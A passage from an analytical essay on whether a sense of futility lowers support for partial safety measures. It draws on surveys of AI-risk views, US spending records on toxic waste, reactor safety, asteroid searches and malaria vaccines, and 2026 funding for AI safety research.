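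This is close to the complaint about AI safety, and the number of countries makes it unlikely that the pattern reflects one nation's politics. Mayer and Smith write that fatalism reduces the response to climate change, but surveys of this kind can't establish that. There are at least two other explanations:

- Someone who doesn't want to pay a carbon tax has a motive to decide that the tax would achieve nothing. The reluctance would then come first and the fatalism would be an excuse for it.
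- Someone who distrusts the government may expect its climate policy to fail and may also refuse to give it money for anything. Persuading this person that climate change is solvable might not make them any more willing to pay.

The experiments on fear appeals make it more plausible that belief in a remedy has some causal effect, because the researchers chose who received the information. But the participants were mostly deciding about their own health. To test this for climate change, researchers could give a random half of respondents good evidence that a policy would reduce warming, then ask everyone what they would pay for it.

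The result is also hard to apply to partial measures. Some respondents who call climate change unstoppable and refuse to pay might still believe that a policy would slow it, which is a partial reduction, so they would be dismissing a benefit they accept is real. Others might think the policy would make no difference, in which case refusing is reasonable. A survey that asks only whether climate change can be stopped cannot distinguish between the two groups.

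### A Harvard audience hears about extinction

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a small survey of an audience that became more worried about AI. The event was a March 2026 talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections, and then took questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after the event.

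| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of existential risk from AI | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

In this audience, estimates of the danger and support for making it a priority both rose. If people gave up on a danger as it came to seem larger, support should have fallen. Growiec and Prettner's theory also predicts that greater danger weakens the incentive to prevent extinction.

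With 89 people, the rise in support from 93% to 96% is a net gain of only about two people. The change in strong agreement is more informative, at about 11 people. Because nearly everyone agreed at the start, support had little room to rise, which makes it hard to tell how much the event increased it. But support could easily have fallen, as would be expected if people felt that acting was futile, and the high starting level doesn't explain why it didn't.

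Self-selection is a bigger problem. The audience chose to attend a talk about how AI could kill everyone, and people who already thought the situation was hopeless had less reason to come. Before the talk, the audience's median estimate of the risk was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Its support for making the risk a global priority was also far higher than in two other surveys. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. Kestin and Soares add that respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, despite answering anonymously. There was also no comparison group that attended a different talk.

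The wording of the questions matters more here than the sample size. Kestin and Soares asked for the probability of disaster on the assumption that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who answered 70% was estimating the risk if nobody stepped in. They might think regulation would cut the figure to 5% or leave it at 70%, and only the second belief would be a sign of fatalism. Agreeing with the statement about a global priority also doesn't show whether someone is fatalistic, because they can agree without giving anything up or being confident that the effort would succeed.

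The audience may not have been thinking of partial measures either. The book's title suggests a complete remedy, not building the technology at all. Some of those who strongly agreed after the talk may have wanted a ban, and might have been unimpressed by a programme that would lower the risk from 70% to 69%.

### How AI researchers rank safety work

Kestin and Soares adapted their question about risk from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Among the 1,321 who answered that version of the question, the mean estimate was 16.2%, far above the median, because some gave very large estimates. According to the survey's report, respondents also broadly agreed that society should give more priority to research on minimising AI risks.

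That agreement is hard to reconcile with a general sense among researchers that safety work is pointless. But someone who puts the risk at 5% expects things to go well and has little to feel hopeless about. A better test would compare researchers who think catastrophe is likely with those who put the risk at, say, 10%. If futility lowers support, the most pessimistic should want less safety research than their moderately worried colleagues. Even that test would need a measure of whether they thought the research could work. Respondents who want safety research to get "more" priority than it does now may also want only slightly more, and researchers in the field might benefit from the extra grants.

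### What experts expect partial measures to achieve

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked more directly what safety measures would do. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. The study covered 24 AI risks, and each of the 272 experts rated those within their expertise. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than extinction.

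The experts did this for two scenarios. In the first, organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no measures specific to AI. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The expected severity of all 24 risks was lower with these pragmatic measures, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The probability of catastrophic harm also fell:

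| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures | Share of the probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% | 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% | 59% |
| Misaligned AI | 17% | 9% | 47% |

The experts' average estimates, which are rounded here, imply that affordable measures would remove roughly two fifths to three fifths of the probability of each of these risks. A cut from 22% to 12% in the chance of a disaster costing at least $100 billion would save at least $10 billion in expectation.

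Almost none of the experts who gave such answers could have believed that partial measures do nothing. Yet the panel still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% probability of catastrophic harm, and gave five of them more than 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment with inequality. One expert wrote of dangerous capabilities that "Even with safety measures in place, the potential for catastrophic misuse remains." On average, then, the panel rated both response efficacy and residual risk as high. Both are needed to test whether residual risk makes people dismiss a measure that they think works.

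Saeri and colleagues didn't test this, because they never asked the experts whether the measures were worth paying for. In their discussion, they say the results suggest that much more action is needed, since many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. A fatalist could take the same 12% remaining risk as a reason not to act.

The size of the experts' reductions is less reliable than their direction. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the second scenario short to avoid anchoring people on numbers, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies, such as voluntary testing or binding international rules. Nobody put a cost on the package either, so the figures don't measure how much risk a dollar removes, which is the number missing from Jones's model. Asking people to rate a world without new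 measures and then one with cost-effective measures also encourages a lower second answer.

Experts who work on AI risk may have more faith in these measures than the funders and voters who make many of the decisions. Neither Saeri and colleagues nor Kestin and Soares measured fatalism about AI directly. Measuring it would require asking people how much they expect a measure to reduce the risk, and then whether they would pay for a reduction of that size. Researchers could then ask people who expect a real reduction but would not pay for it to explain why. Some would say that the money could do more good elsewhere, which is a judgement about cost-effectiveness. Others would say that the catastrophe might happen anyway, and only that answer shows a sense of futility.

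Researchers would also have to separate people's doubts about a measure from doubts about their own influence. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk, taking into account their ability to act. For most risks, the median rating was 4 or 5 for the developers of general-purpose AI and for governments and other rule-makers, but 2 or 3 for the people affected. One expert wrote that those people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". A citizen who says "there is nothing I can do about AI" may be largely right, and may still want the government to pay for safety research.

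## Spending records from other hazards

Governments and health agencies regularly decide whether to pay for partial measures. These decisions are better evidence about funding than survey answers, because the people deciding had limited budgets and had to give something up. The records below cover American life-saving programmes in general, toxic waste, nuclear reactors, asteroids and malaria. Institutions paid for many partial measures, and when they refused or delayed one, officials usually gave reasons other than the risk that would remain.

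### What Americans paid for a year of life

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) gathered published estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. It divided each measure's net cost by the years of life it would save. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

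| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxins | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 measures | $42,000 |

Tammy Tengs and John Graham, of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, then asked how many more lives the same money could have saved. They took the 185 measures with national figures and had experts estimate what share of the people who could benefit from each one received it. In a report for the NCPA, a free-market think tank, Tengs puts the cost of these measures at $21.4 billion a year and their benefit at 592,000 years of life. If the country had spent the same money on the measures that saved a year of life at the lowest cost, it would have saved 1.23 million years. Graham used the term "statistical murder" for the difference, which comes to about 60,000 lives a year.

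Tengs found no relationship between how cost-effective a measure was and how widely the country used it. Screening Black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of them went unscreened. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year saved, and the plants applied them in full.

These figures suggest haphazard spending more than a dislike of partial measures. About 80% of pregnant smokers were advised to quit, although this is a very partial measure because many ignore the advice.

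The estimate of 60,000 lives is much less secure than the spread in costs. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, points out that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental controls, 79 of which the EPA never put into effect. Tengs told a Senate committee that the study treated only 20 of the 185 measures as completely unused. The study must therefore have treated at least 59 of the controls that the EPA never imposed as at least partly in use. Tengs suggested that some companies might have adopted them anyway. Heinzerling finds this implausible because the controls were so expensive. If nobody was paying for them, there was no money to move to other measures.

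More than half of the potential gain was in medicine, where this objection is weaker. But some of the money for extra medical care may have been expected to come from the same unused controls. Tengs (2002) maintains in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* that moving money to more cost-effective measures would save additional lives. That claim is easier to defend than the figure of 60,000, because it requires only that the country was actually paying for some of the expensive measures.

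Heinzerling also objects to how the study valued lives. The study discounted future years of life by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year. This makes toxin control look worse, because it mainly prevents cancers that take a long time to develop. The study also left out illnesses that don't kill and damage to ecosystems.

The list included bans on 31 asbestos products, which are closer to complete fixes than most safety measures. According to Heinzerling, the EPA never banned ten of the products, and a court overturned the bans on the other 21, partly because it disagreed with the agency's cost-benefit analysis. American institutions could evidently reject a nearly complete fix they thought cost too much.

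### The last traces of toxic waste

Superfund, the US federal programme for cleaning up the worst toxic waste sites, is the best-known case of heavy spending on small remaining risks. Its annual spending rose from under $400 million in 1985 to more than $1.4 billion in 1995, as Viscusi reports, and private companies bore about half of the total clean-up costs.

*The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1997) examined 150 sites where the EPA chose a clean-up plan in 1991 or 1992. It combined the agency's measurements of chemicals with data on who lived nearby to estimate that, without any clean-up, the sites would cause 731 cases of cancer over 30 years. The clean-ups would cost $2.2 billion, or about $3 million per case, which is within the range that American regulators accept for preventing a death.

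The average hides enormous differences between sites. The median clean-up would prevent only 0.017 cases, at a cost of $384 million per case. Viscusi and Hamilton's totals imply this division of the money:

| Sites | Total cost | Cancer cases prevented | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger clean-ups costing under $5 million per case | $72 million | 704 | $0.1 million |
| Larger clean-ups costing $5–100 million per case | $521 million | 22 | $24 million |
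| All the others | about $1.6 billion | 5 | about $320 million |

The other clean-ups include some smaller ones that were good value, but together they took nearly three quarters of the money and prevented fewer than 1% of the cases. A single site in Sunnyvale, California, accounted for 652 of the 731 cases, so the contrast depends heavily on the estimate for that site. On the 1997 figures, about 97% of the spending went to prevent 4% of the cases. Porter, reviewing Hamilton and Viscusi's 1999 book *Calculating Risks?*, quotes a starker split, with 95% of spending going to remove 0.5% of the cancer risk.

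The calculations used the EPA's cautious assumptions, which tend to overstate the risk. For example, the agency assumed someone would drink two litres of a site's groundwater nearly every day for 30 years. When Viscusi and Hamilton used average chemical concentrations, assumed a ten-year delay before cancers appear and discounted costs and benefits at 3% a year, the median cost rose to $6.4 billion per case.

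These figures mostly show that the EPA cleaned up sites that threatened very few people. They don't show how much it spent on removing the last part of the risk at any one site, which would require the cost of each stage of the clean-up. Viscusi and Hamilton's best example of such spending is a waste dump in New Hampshire, where most of the work was already complete. One company went to court over a further $9.3 million to burn the remaining contaminated soil. Burning it would raise the number of days a year on which children could safely eat small amounts of the dirt from 70 to 245. But the site was a swamp where no children played, and at least half of the volatile chemicals would probably evaporate within a few years.

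This spending looks like the zero-risk bias that Baron and colleagues tested with imaginary landfills, but it also had a legal reason. In 1986, Congress directed the EPA to prefer remedies that "permanently and significantly" reduce hazardous waste, which discouraged cheaper partial measures such as containing the waste or restricting land use. Congress also required clean-ups to meet federal standards from other programmes and any stricter state standards.

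According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste*, Congress wrote the rule to stop the Reagan administration from favouring polluters, as critics alleged it had been doing. A legislature that distrusts an agency has a reason to demand complete clean-ups even if its members have no bias towards zero risk, because it is easier to check whether officials have removed all the waste than whether they have judged fairly how much to leave.

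The EPA's rules also directed money towards tiny risks. Under its 1991 guidance, a site generally needed no clean-up if a person's lifetime risk of cancer was below 1 in 10,000 and other health and environmental tests raised no concern. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, managers could still order a clean-up if they explained why. The agency calculated the risk to one exposed person, regardless of how many people were exposed. It also assumed that people would move onto empty sites if development was possible, so a site where nobody lived could qualify for clean-up as easily as a town.

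Psychology probably had some influence too. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton studied clean-up decisions at 130 sites and found that political factors and biases in risk perception largely explained regulators' target risk levels. The biases were anchoring (staying too close to an initial figure) and availability (overrating dangers that easily come to mind). Either could lead to excessive clean-ups even if regulators had no particular preference for eliminating risk entirely.

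Counting only cancers also understates the benefits of Superfund clean-ups. A critic in *The Superfund Debate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the main danger at old mining sites, which are among the most expensive to clean, is often nerve damage from lead. *The Benefits of Cleaning Superfund Sites*, from Duke's Nicholas School, reports that clean-ups raised the price of houses within a kilometre by 19.4%, though the researchers had not yet established whether such gains exceeded the costs. These benefits weaken the case that the programme as a whole wasted money, but they do little to justify burning the soil of an uninhabited swamp.

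### A price for each unit of radiation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a rule for deciding which partial improvements to require. Plant owners must do whatever the commission considers necessary for adequate protection of the public, regardless of cost. To require safety improvements beyond that, the commission generally has to show that a change would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost.

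Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculate part of a safety measure's benefit by putting a dollar value on radiation exposure. They add up the doses that everyone would receive, measured in person-rem. One person-rem could be a dose of 1 rem to one person or a thousandth of a rem to each of 1,000 people. In 1995 the staff valued a statistical life at $3 million and assumed that each person-rem did harm equivalent to a 7 in 10,000 chance of death. Multiplying the two gives $2,100, which NRC (1995) rounded to $2,000.

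Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would expose the surrounding population to a total of 5 million person-rem. New equipment would halve that chance for the reactor's remaining 20 years.

1. The yearly probability of an accident falls by 1 in 200,000.
2. The expected dose falls by 5,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 25 person-rem a year.
3. At $2,000 per person-rem, the health benefit is worth $50,000 a year.
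4. Over 20 years, discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is worth about $530,000 today.

If the equipment costs $400,000, the health benefit alone justifies it. If it costs $1 million, the NRC would need to find another $470,000 of benefits, such as avoided property damage. The remaining half of the accident risk doesn't affect the answer, as the linear rule in cost-benefit analysis requires.

The result depends heavily on the price of a dose. Before 1995, the NRC used $1,000 per person-rem without discounting, and that figure also had to cover property damage outside the plant. Under that rule, the same equipment would have been worth $1,000 × 25 × 20 = $500,000. Doubling the price made little difference to the total in this example because the NRC also began discounting, although it could now add the property damage separately.

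The commission then kept the $2,000 figure for more than 25 years. Its staff proposed an update in 2017, and the commission approved publication in January 2022 (Vietti-Cook, 2022, *Revised Staff Requirements*). The new price is $5,200 in 2014 dollars, based on a value of $9 million per statistical life (NRC, 2022). At that price, the equipment in the example is worth about $1.4 million, so the $1 million version passes. An outdated price can therefore block a worthwhile partial measure even if nobody involved thinks the measure is futile.

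The requirement that a change substantially increase protection is a separate obstacle. A $10,000 change that prevents $20,000 of expected harm is good value, but the commission may reject it because it reduces risk too little. The requirement spares plant owners from having to make one minor change after another. But the commission could also reject, one at a time, several small improvements that would be worth making together.

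After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered requiring filters on the emergency vents of 31 American reactors of similar design. The filters would have trapped much of the radioactive material released when operators vented gas to relieve pressure in a severe accident, but they would not have prevented the accident. The staff estimated that the filters would cost roughly $15 million per reactor, more than the benefits they could put a price on. They still recommended the filters in 2012, mainly because an extra layer of protection would help if their estimates were wrong. In 2013, the commission ordered better vents without requiring filters, and in 2015 it ended work on a possible filtering rule. It decided against the filters because their calculated benefits were too small, and the staff's argument about uncertainty did not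 persuade it otherwise.

### Two searches for asteroids

Finding an asteroid early could give governments time to deflect it or evacuate people. A search that misses some asteroids therefore reduces the risk without removing it, and NASA has had two search goals that each allow it to miss a tenth of them.

In 1998, NASA set itself ten years to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. An impact by one could cause a global catastrophe. Four years earlier, astronomers had watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, which made the danger easy to imagine. The search relied largely on existing telescopes and cost about $4 million a year for much of the following decade. It reached its goal a few years late. By 2011, astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981, or 93%.

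NASA asked a team of scientists whether to look for asteroids under a kilometre across as well as larger ones. In 2003, the team estimated the average deaths and damage that undiscovered asteroids would cause, and compared their monetary value with the cost of various telescopes. It recommended finding 90% of potentially hazardous asteroids at least 140 metres across, which would remove about 90% of the risk from asteroids under a kilometre. It estimated that this would cost between $236 million and $397 million, and concluded that the benefits would greatly exceed the cost. The team also wanted future goals to include how much risk a search would eliminate, so that Congress could compare that with the price.

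Congress made the 140-metre goal law in 2005, with a deadline at the end of 2020, but did not fund the new telescope that the goal would require. In 2007, NASA said it could not start such a programme within its budget. By the deadline, astronomers had found only about 40% of the asteroids. In 2022, NASA proposed delaying its planned infrared telescope, NEO Surveyor, by two years while it paid for other missions. Later that year, it committed to launching the telescope by June 2028 at a cost of about $1.2 billion, three times the top of the 2003 range without adjusting for inflation.

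Both searches aimed to find 90% of their target asteroids, so the share left undiscovered cannot explain why only the first went well. Cost is a more likely reason. NASA could fit the first search's few million dollars a year into its existing budget, but a new space telescope for the second had to compete with other missions. The first search had also covered the most destructive asteroids, so the remaining danger was smaller, though still worth reducing according to the 2003 study. If officials had strongly wanted to eliminate the risk, they would have hurried to find the remaining asteroids.

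### A vaccine that prevents a third of malaria cases

The malaria vaccine RTS,S leaves most of the risk in place. Its main trial included more than 15,000 infants and children in seven African countries. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in April 2015, showed that four doses prevented 36% of malaria cases over about four years among children aged 5 to 17 months at the start. In younger infants, they prevented 26%.

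The World Health Organization (WHO) did not recommend the vaccine for wide use until October 2021, six and a half years later. European regulators had given it a favourable opinion in July 2015. In October 2015, WHO's advisers asked for pilot programmes before any general recommendation, and the pilots began in Malawi, Ghana and Kenya in 2019. Finding donors and preparing the three programmes took up part of the delay.

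WHO's advisers gave several reasons for caution:

- **The fourth dose.** Without it, the trial found almost no overall protection against severe malaria in the older children, compared with 32% with it. Children were due to receive it at around two years old, after most routine infant vaccinations, and nobody knew how many families would return.
- **Possible harm.** Vaccinated children had more cases of meningitis and, in the older group, of cerebral malaria. Deaths were also higher among vaccinated girls than among girls in the comparison group. All of these differences could have arisen by chance, but the trial could not settle the matter.
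- **Deaths.** The trial had not shown that the vaccine reduced deaths overall, partly because children in it received good medical care and few of them died.

Low efficacy made these objections harder to dismiss, though none of them was that a vaccine is pointless if most malaria remains. In 2015, a comparison of four mathematical models predicted that fully vaccinating 100,000 children in places with moderate or high rates of malaria would prevent about 484 deaths, or one for every 207 children. A side effect that killed one child in 207 would cancel that gain. If a vaccine prevented more deaths, a suspected harm would have to be more serious to outweigh the benefit.

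Waiting for better evidence would also lead to about 4,800 more deaths for every million children who missed the vaccine, on the models' central estimate. At an assumed $5 per dose, four doses each for 100,000 children would cost $2 million, or about $4,100 per death prevented, excluding delivery. That is similar to the cost per death prevented by the best global health charities. WHO therefore delayed vaccinations that looked like very good value on the central estimate, to gather evidence on whether that estimate was right.

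By October 2021, the pilots had reached more than 800,000 children without confirming the suspected harms, and severe malaria had fallen by about 30% where RTS,S was in use. WHO then recommended the vaccine, although its efficacy was about the same as in 2015. A second vaccine, R21, prevented about 75% of cases in its first year where children received it just before the malaria season. WHO recommended it in October 2023, within months of its main trial results. R21's higher efficacy may have helped, but WHO also had years of pilot data on RTS,S, which is very similar.

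### What funded and stalled measures had in common

How much of the risk a measure would leave behind doesn't separate the funded measures from the stalled ones.

| Measure | Extent of the reduction | Who would pay | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superfund clean-ups | Often nearly all of a site's risk | Polluters and the federal government | Funded, often at very high cost per case |
| Filters on reactor vents | Part of the harm from an accident | Plant owners | Rejected |
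| Search for asteroids over 1 km | 90% of the asteroids | NASA, from its existing budget | Completed a few years late |
| Search for asteroids over 140 m | 90% of the asteroids | NASA, with new money | Missed its 2020 deadline |
| RTS,S vaccine | About a third of cases | Donors and African governments | Delayed, then funded |

Measures were funded most easily when the law required someone to pay, as with Superfund, or when the cost was small enough for an existing budget, as with the first asteroid search. They stalled when they needed a large new sum, when officials suspected they might do harm, or when their estimated benefits were lower than their cost. There were exceptions. Superfund clean-ups went ahead even though their estimated benefits were far below their cost, and a favourable estimate wasn't enough to get the search for smaller asteroids funded on time.

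Superfund fits a preference for complete fixes better than the other cases do. Its rules directly discouraged partial measures, which led to more spending on complete clean-ups rather than less spending on toxic waste. If the same preference shapes spending across a government, partial measures against one hazard could lose money to complete fixes for another, even if nobody calls the partial measures futile. However, none of these records tracks money moving between hazards.

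The pattern is weak evidence about causes because there are only a handful of cases and several explanations fit each one. The first asteroid search was cheap, dealt with the worst impacts and followed a spectacular collision on Jupiter, and any of these could have been the reason it got funded. Officials also have an incentive to give reasons that sound respectable. Someone who privately thought a vaccine with 36% efficacy was hardly worth funding could have cited the fourth dose as their objection instead.

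The cases are also far from a random sample. Economists studied Superfund because it had a reputation for waste, and RTS,S is well known partly because WHO eventually recommended it. If officials dismiss a partial measure as pointless early on, probably nobody will run a trial or write a cost-benefit study of it, so the cases where that objection had the most effect may have left no record.

People can count the outcomes of all these hazards, or at least estimate them from experience. WHO could resolve its doubts about RTS,S by vaccinating hundreds of thousands of children and comparing how many fell ill, and astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have yet to find. Nobody can run a pilot to see whether an AI safety programme lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. Partial measures against AI catastrophe might therefore be harder to fund than these records suggest, even if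 funders accept the remaining risk.

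## Spending records from AI safety

Funders have greatly increased their giving to AI safety since 2024. The fullest record is Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), an update from an American grantmaker that changed its name from Open Philanthropy in late 2025. It gives these commitments:

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
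|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

Fieldbuilding means training researchers and helping new organisations start. The 2026 figure for AI is a forecast, but Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. In March, Alexander Berger had warned in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

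### Who else pays

A few very large grants account for much of the growth. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation in which Geoffrey Irving leads "rigorous alignment research". That is more than the $157 million Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave in 2025 across more than 200 grants. Coefficient Giving also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

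These are commitments, which the recipients will spend later. Redwood's grant comes to about $35 million a year and Epoch's to about $23 million a year, so safety work in 2026 has probably grown less than the commitments have.

The British government's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund called the Alignment Project. In February 2026 it had over £27 million (about $35 million) for about 60 projects, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is around £450,000 per project, or less if the money also has to cover the second round planned for the summer. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and research bodies in Canada and Australia also back the fund.

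LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, received a much larger public award. Canada and Germany are giving it C$300 million (somewhat more than US$200 million), according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of computing to British researchers over five years. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports that the computing is for testing the safety of AI agents and strengthening safeguards. Nvidia valued the donation itself, and providing the computing may cost it less than giving the same sum in cash. Some of the computing will go to a lab that explores new open-source AI architectures, so outsiders may find it hard to tell how much of the work is about safety.

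### The OpenAI Foundation's billion dollars

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become a much larger funder than any of these. Its 26% stake in the company is worth around $130 billion, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In March 2026, the foundation announced that it would invest at least $1 billion over the following year.

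Most of that money is probably not for AI safety. OpenAI lists four purposes: life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programmes. Safety research falls under AI resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who heads that programme, reported that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. But he lists the safety of AI models as only one of the programme's four areas, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity, and the effects of AI on young people. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, or 3% of the headline billion.

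The Foundation's other announcements in 2026 give a rough idea of its priorities:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI resilience | Over $130 million |
| Scientific datasets for health research | Over $125 million |
| First life sciences grants, for diseases such as Alzheimer's | $100 million |
| Community nonprofits | $50 million |

The figure for datasets comes from *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), and the figure for community groups comes from the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). AI resilience makes up about a third of the $405 million total, and its share would be lower if the table included the jobs programme.

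The OpenAI Foundation used to give far less to safety. Observer reports that it gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, including two AI safety grants totaling $1.95 million. It has also promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience but set no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to give that much.

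### Compared with industry spending and GDP

These sources add up to roughly $1.4 billion in outside funding for AI safety in 2026: $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $215 million for LawZero, $130 million from the OpenAI Foundation, $50 million for one year of Nvidia's computing and $35 million for the Alignment Project.

The total counts some multi-year awards in a single year and includes grants for biosecurity and research on children. It leaves out smaller donors, the budgets of government safety institutes, and what AI companies spend on making their own models safe.

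| Comparison | Amount | Multiple of the $1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2025 | Roughly $400 billion | About 280 |
| 1% of US GDP | About $300 billion | About 210 |
| One third of 1% of US GDP | About $100 billion | About 70 |

Outside funders are committing about $3.60 to AI safety in 2026 for every $1,000 that the four technology firms put into data centres, chips and other capital in 2025. According to Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, investors put $23 billion into 29 independent AI labs founded over two years, about 17 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2025 and 2026 combined.

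These ratios show where the industry's money goes, but they don't show that safety gets too little. A data centre costs billions because it contains expensive machines, and its owner expects to earn the money back from customers. Safety research money goes mostly to people, and the field could be adequately funded at a small fraction of the cost of the machines. Whether current funding is adequate depends on how much risk another dollar would remove.

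The GDP figures come from Jones's cost-benefit model and are meant as benchmarks for under-investment. In 2024, 1% of GDP was nearly 1,800 times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety. By 2026 it was about 300 times, so the gap is closing but still huge. However, the model's recommended spending falls to zero in the baseline case once the cost of all ten years is included, so whether the gap shows under-investment depends on the model's assumptions about risk and effectiveness.

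Counting safety spending inside AI companies could raise the total a great deal. If the four technology firms spent the equivalent of 1% of their capital budgets on safety, that would be $4 billion, almost three times the outside funding. Zaremba writes that AI companies are investing substantial resources in model safety but gives no figure. Even if total spending were ten times the recorded amount, it would be less than 5% of the 1% benchmark.

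### Partial measures and guarantees

If funders strongly prefer complete solutions, they should favour projects that promise them. In AI safety, the closest projects are those that aim for guarantees, meaning proofs or designs that rule out certain failures if stated assumptions hold. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a new nonprofit founded by two cryptographers and a former OpenAI safety researcher. They argue that testing can find failures but can't show that important kinds of failure are absent. Their model is modern encryption, whose inventors defined security precisely, then built schemes that met the definition under explicit mathematical assumptions.

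The larger awards divide roughly as follows:

| Recipient or programme | Amount | Purpose | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | C$300 million | A safe-by-design AI that monitors other AIs | Guarantees |
| Resolution | $160 million | Rigorous alignment research | Probably guarantees |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | Drawing top mathematicians into AI safety | Probably guarantees |
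| OpenAI Foundation resilience grants | Over $130 million | Defences, model safety and research on young people | Lowering risk |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | Control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy | Lowering risk |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Data on AI progress | Lowering risk, indirectly |
| Nvidia's computing | $250 million | Testing agents and strengthening safeguards | Lowering risk |
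| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Some 60 projects in many fields | Both |

Projects that lean towards guarantees get about $385 million of $653 million in cash, or 59%, leaving out Nvidia's computing and the mixed Alignment Project. This share depends heavily on how Resolution is classified, since rigorous research need not produce a guarantee. If Resolution is counted among the projects that lower risk, the share drops to 34%. Including Nvidia's computing as well lowers it to 25%.

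On any of these counts, funders are paying for a lot of partial work, so they are unlikely to have a strong preference for complete solutions, though they could still have a milder one. The table covers less than a third of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, and the hundreds of smaller grants it leaves out might divide differently.

Even the largest award for work on guarantees may have been made for other reasons. According to BetaKit, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, presented the LawZero money as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", and part of it will pay for computing infrastructure in Canada. Bengio is also one of the world's best-known AI researchers, so a government might have funded him generously even for a project that promised only to make AI somewhat safer.

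Private investors have put even more money into a company that promises complete safety. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has reportedly raised $8 billion. Singh reports that it advertises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". But the company also intends to make AI more capable, so its investors may mainly want the profits from a superintelligence, whether or not it is safe.

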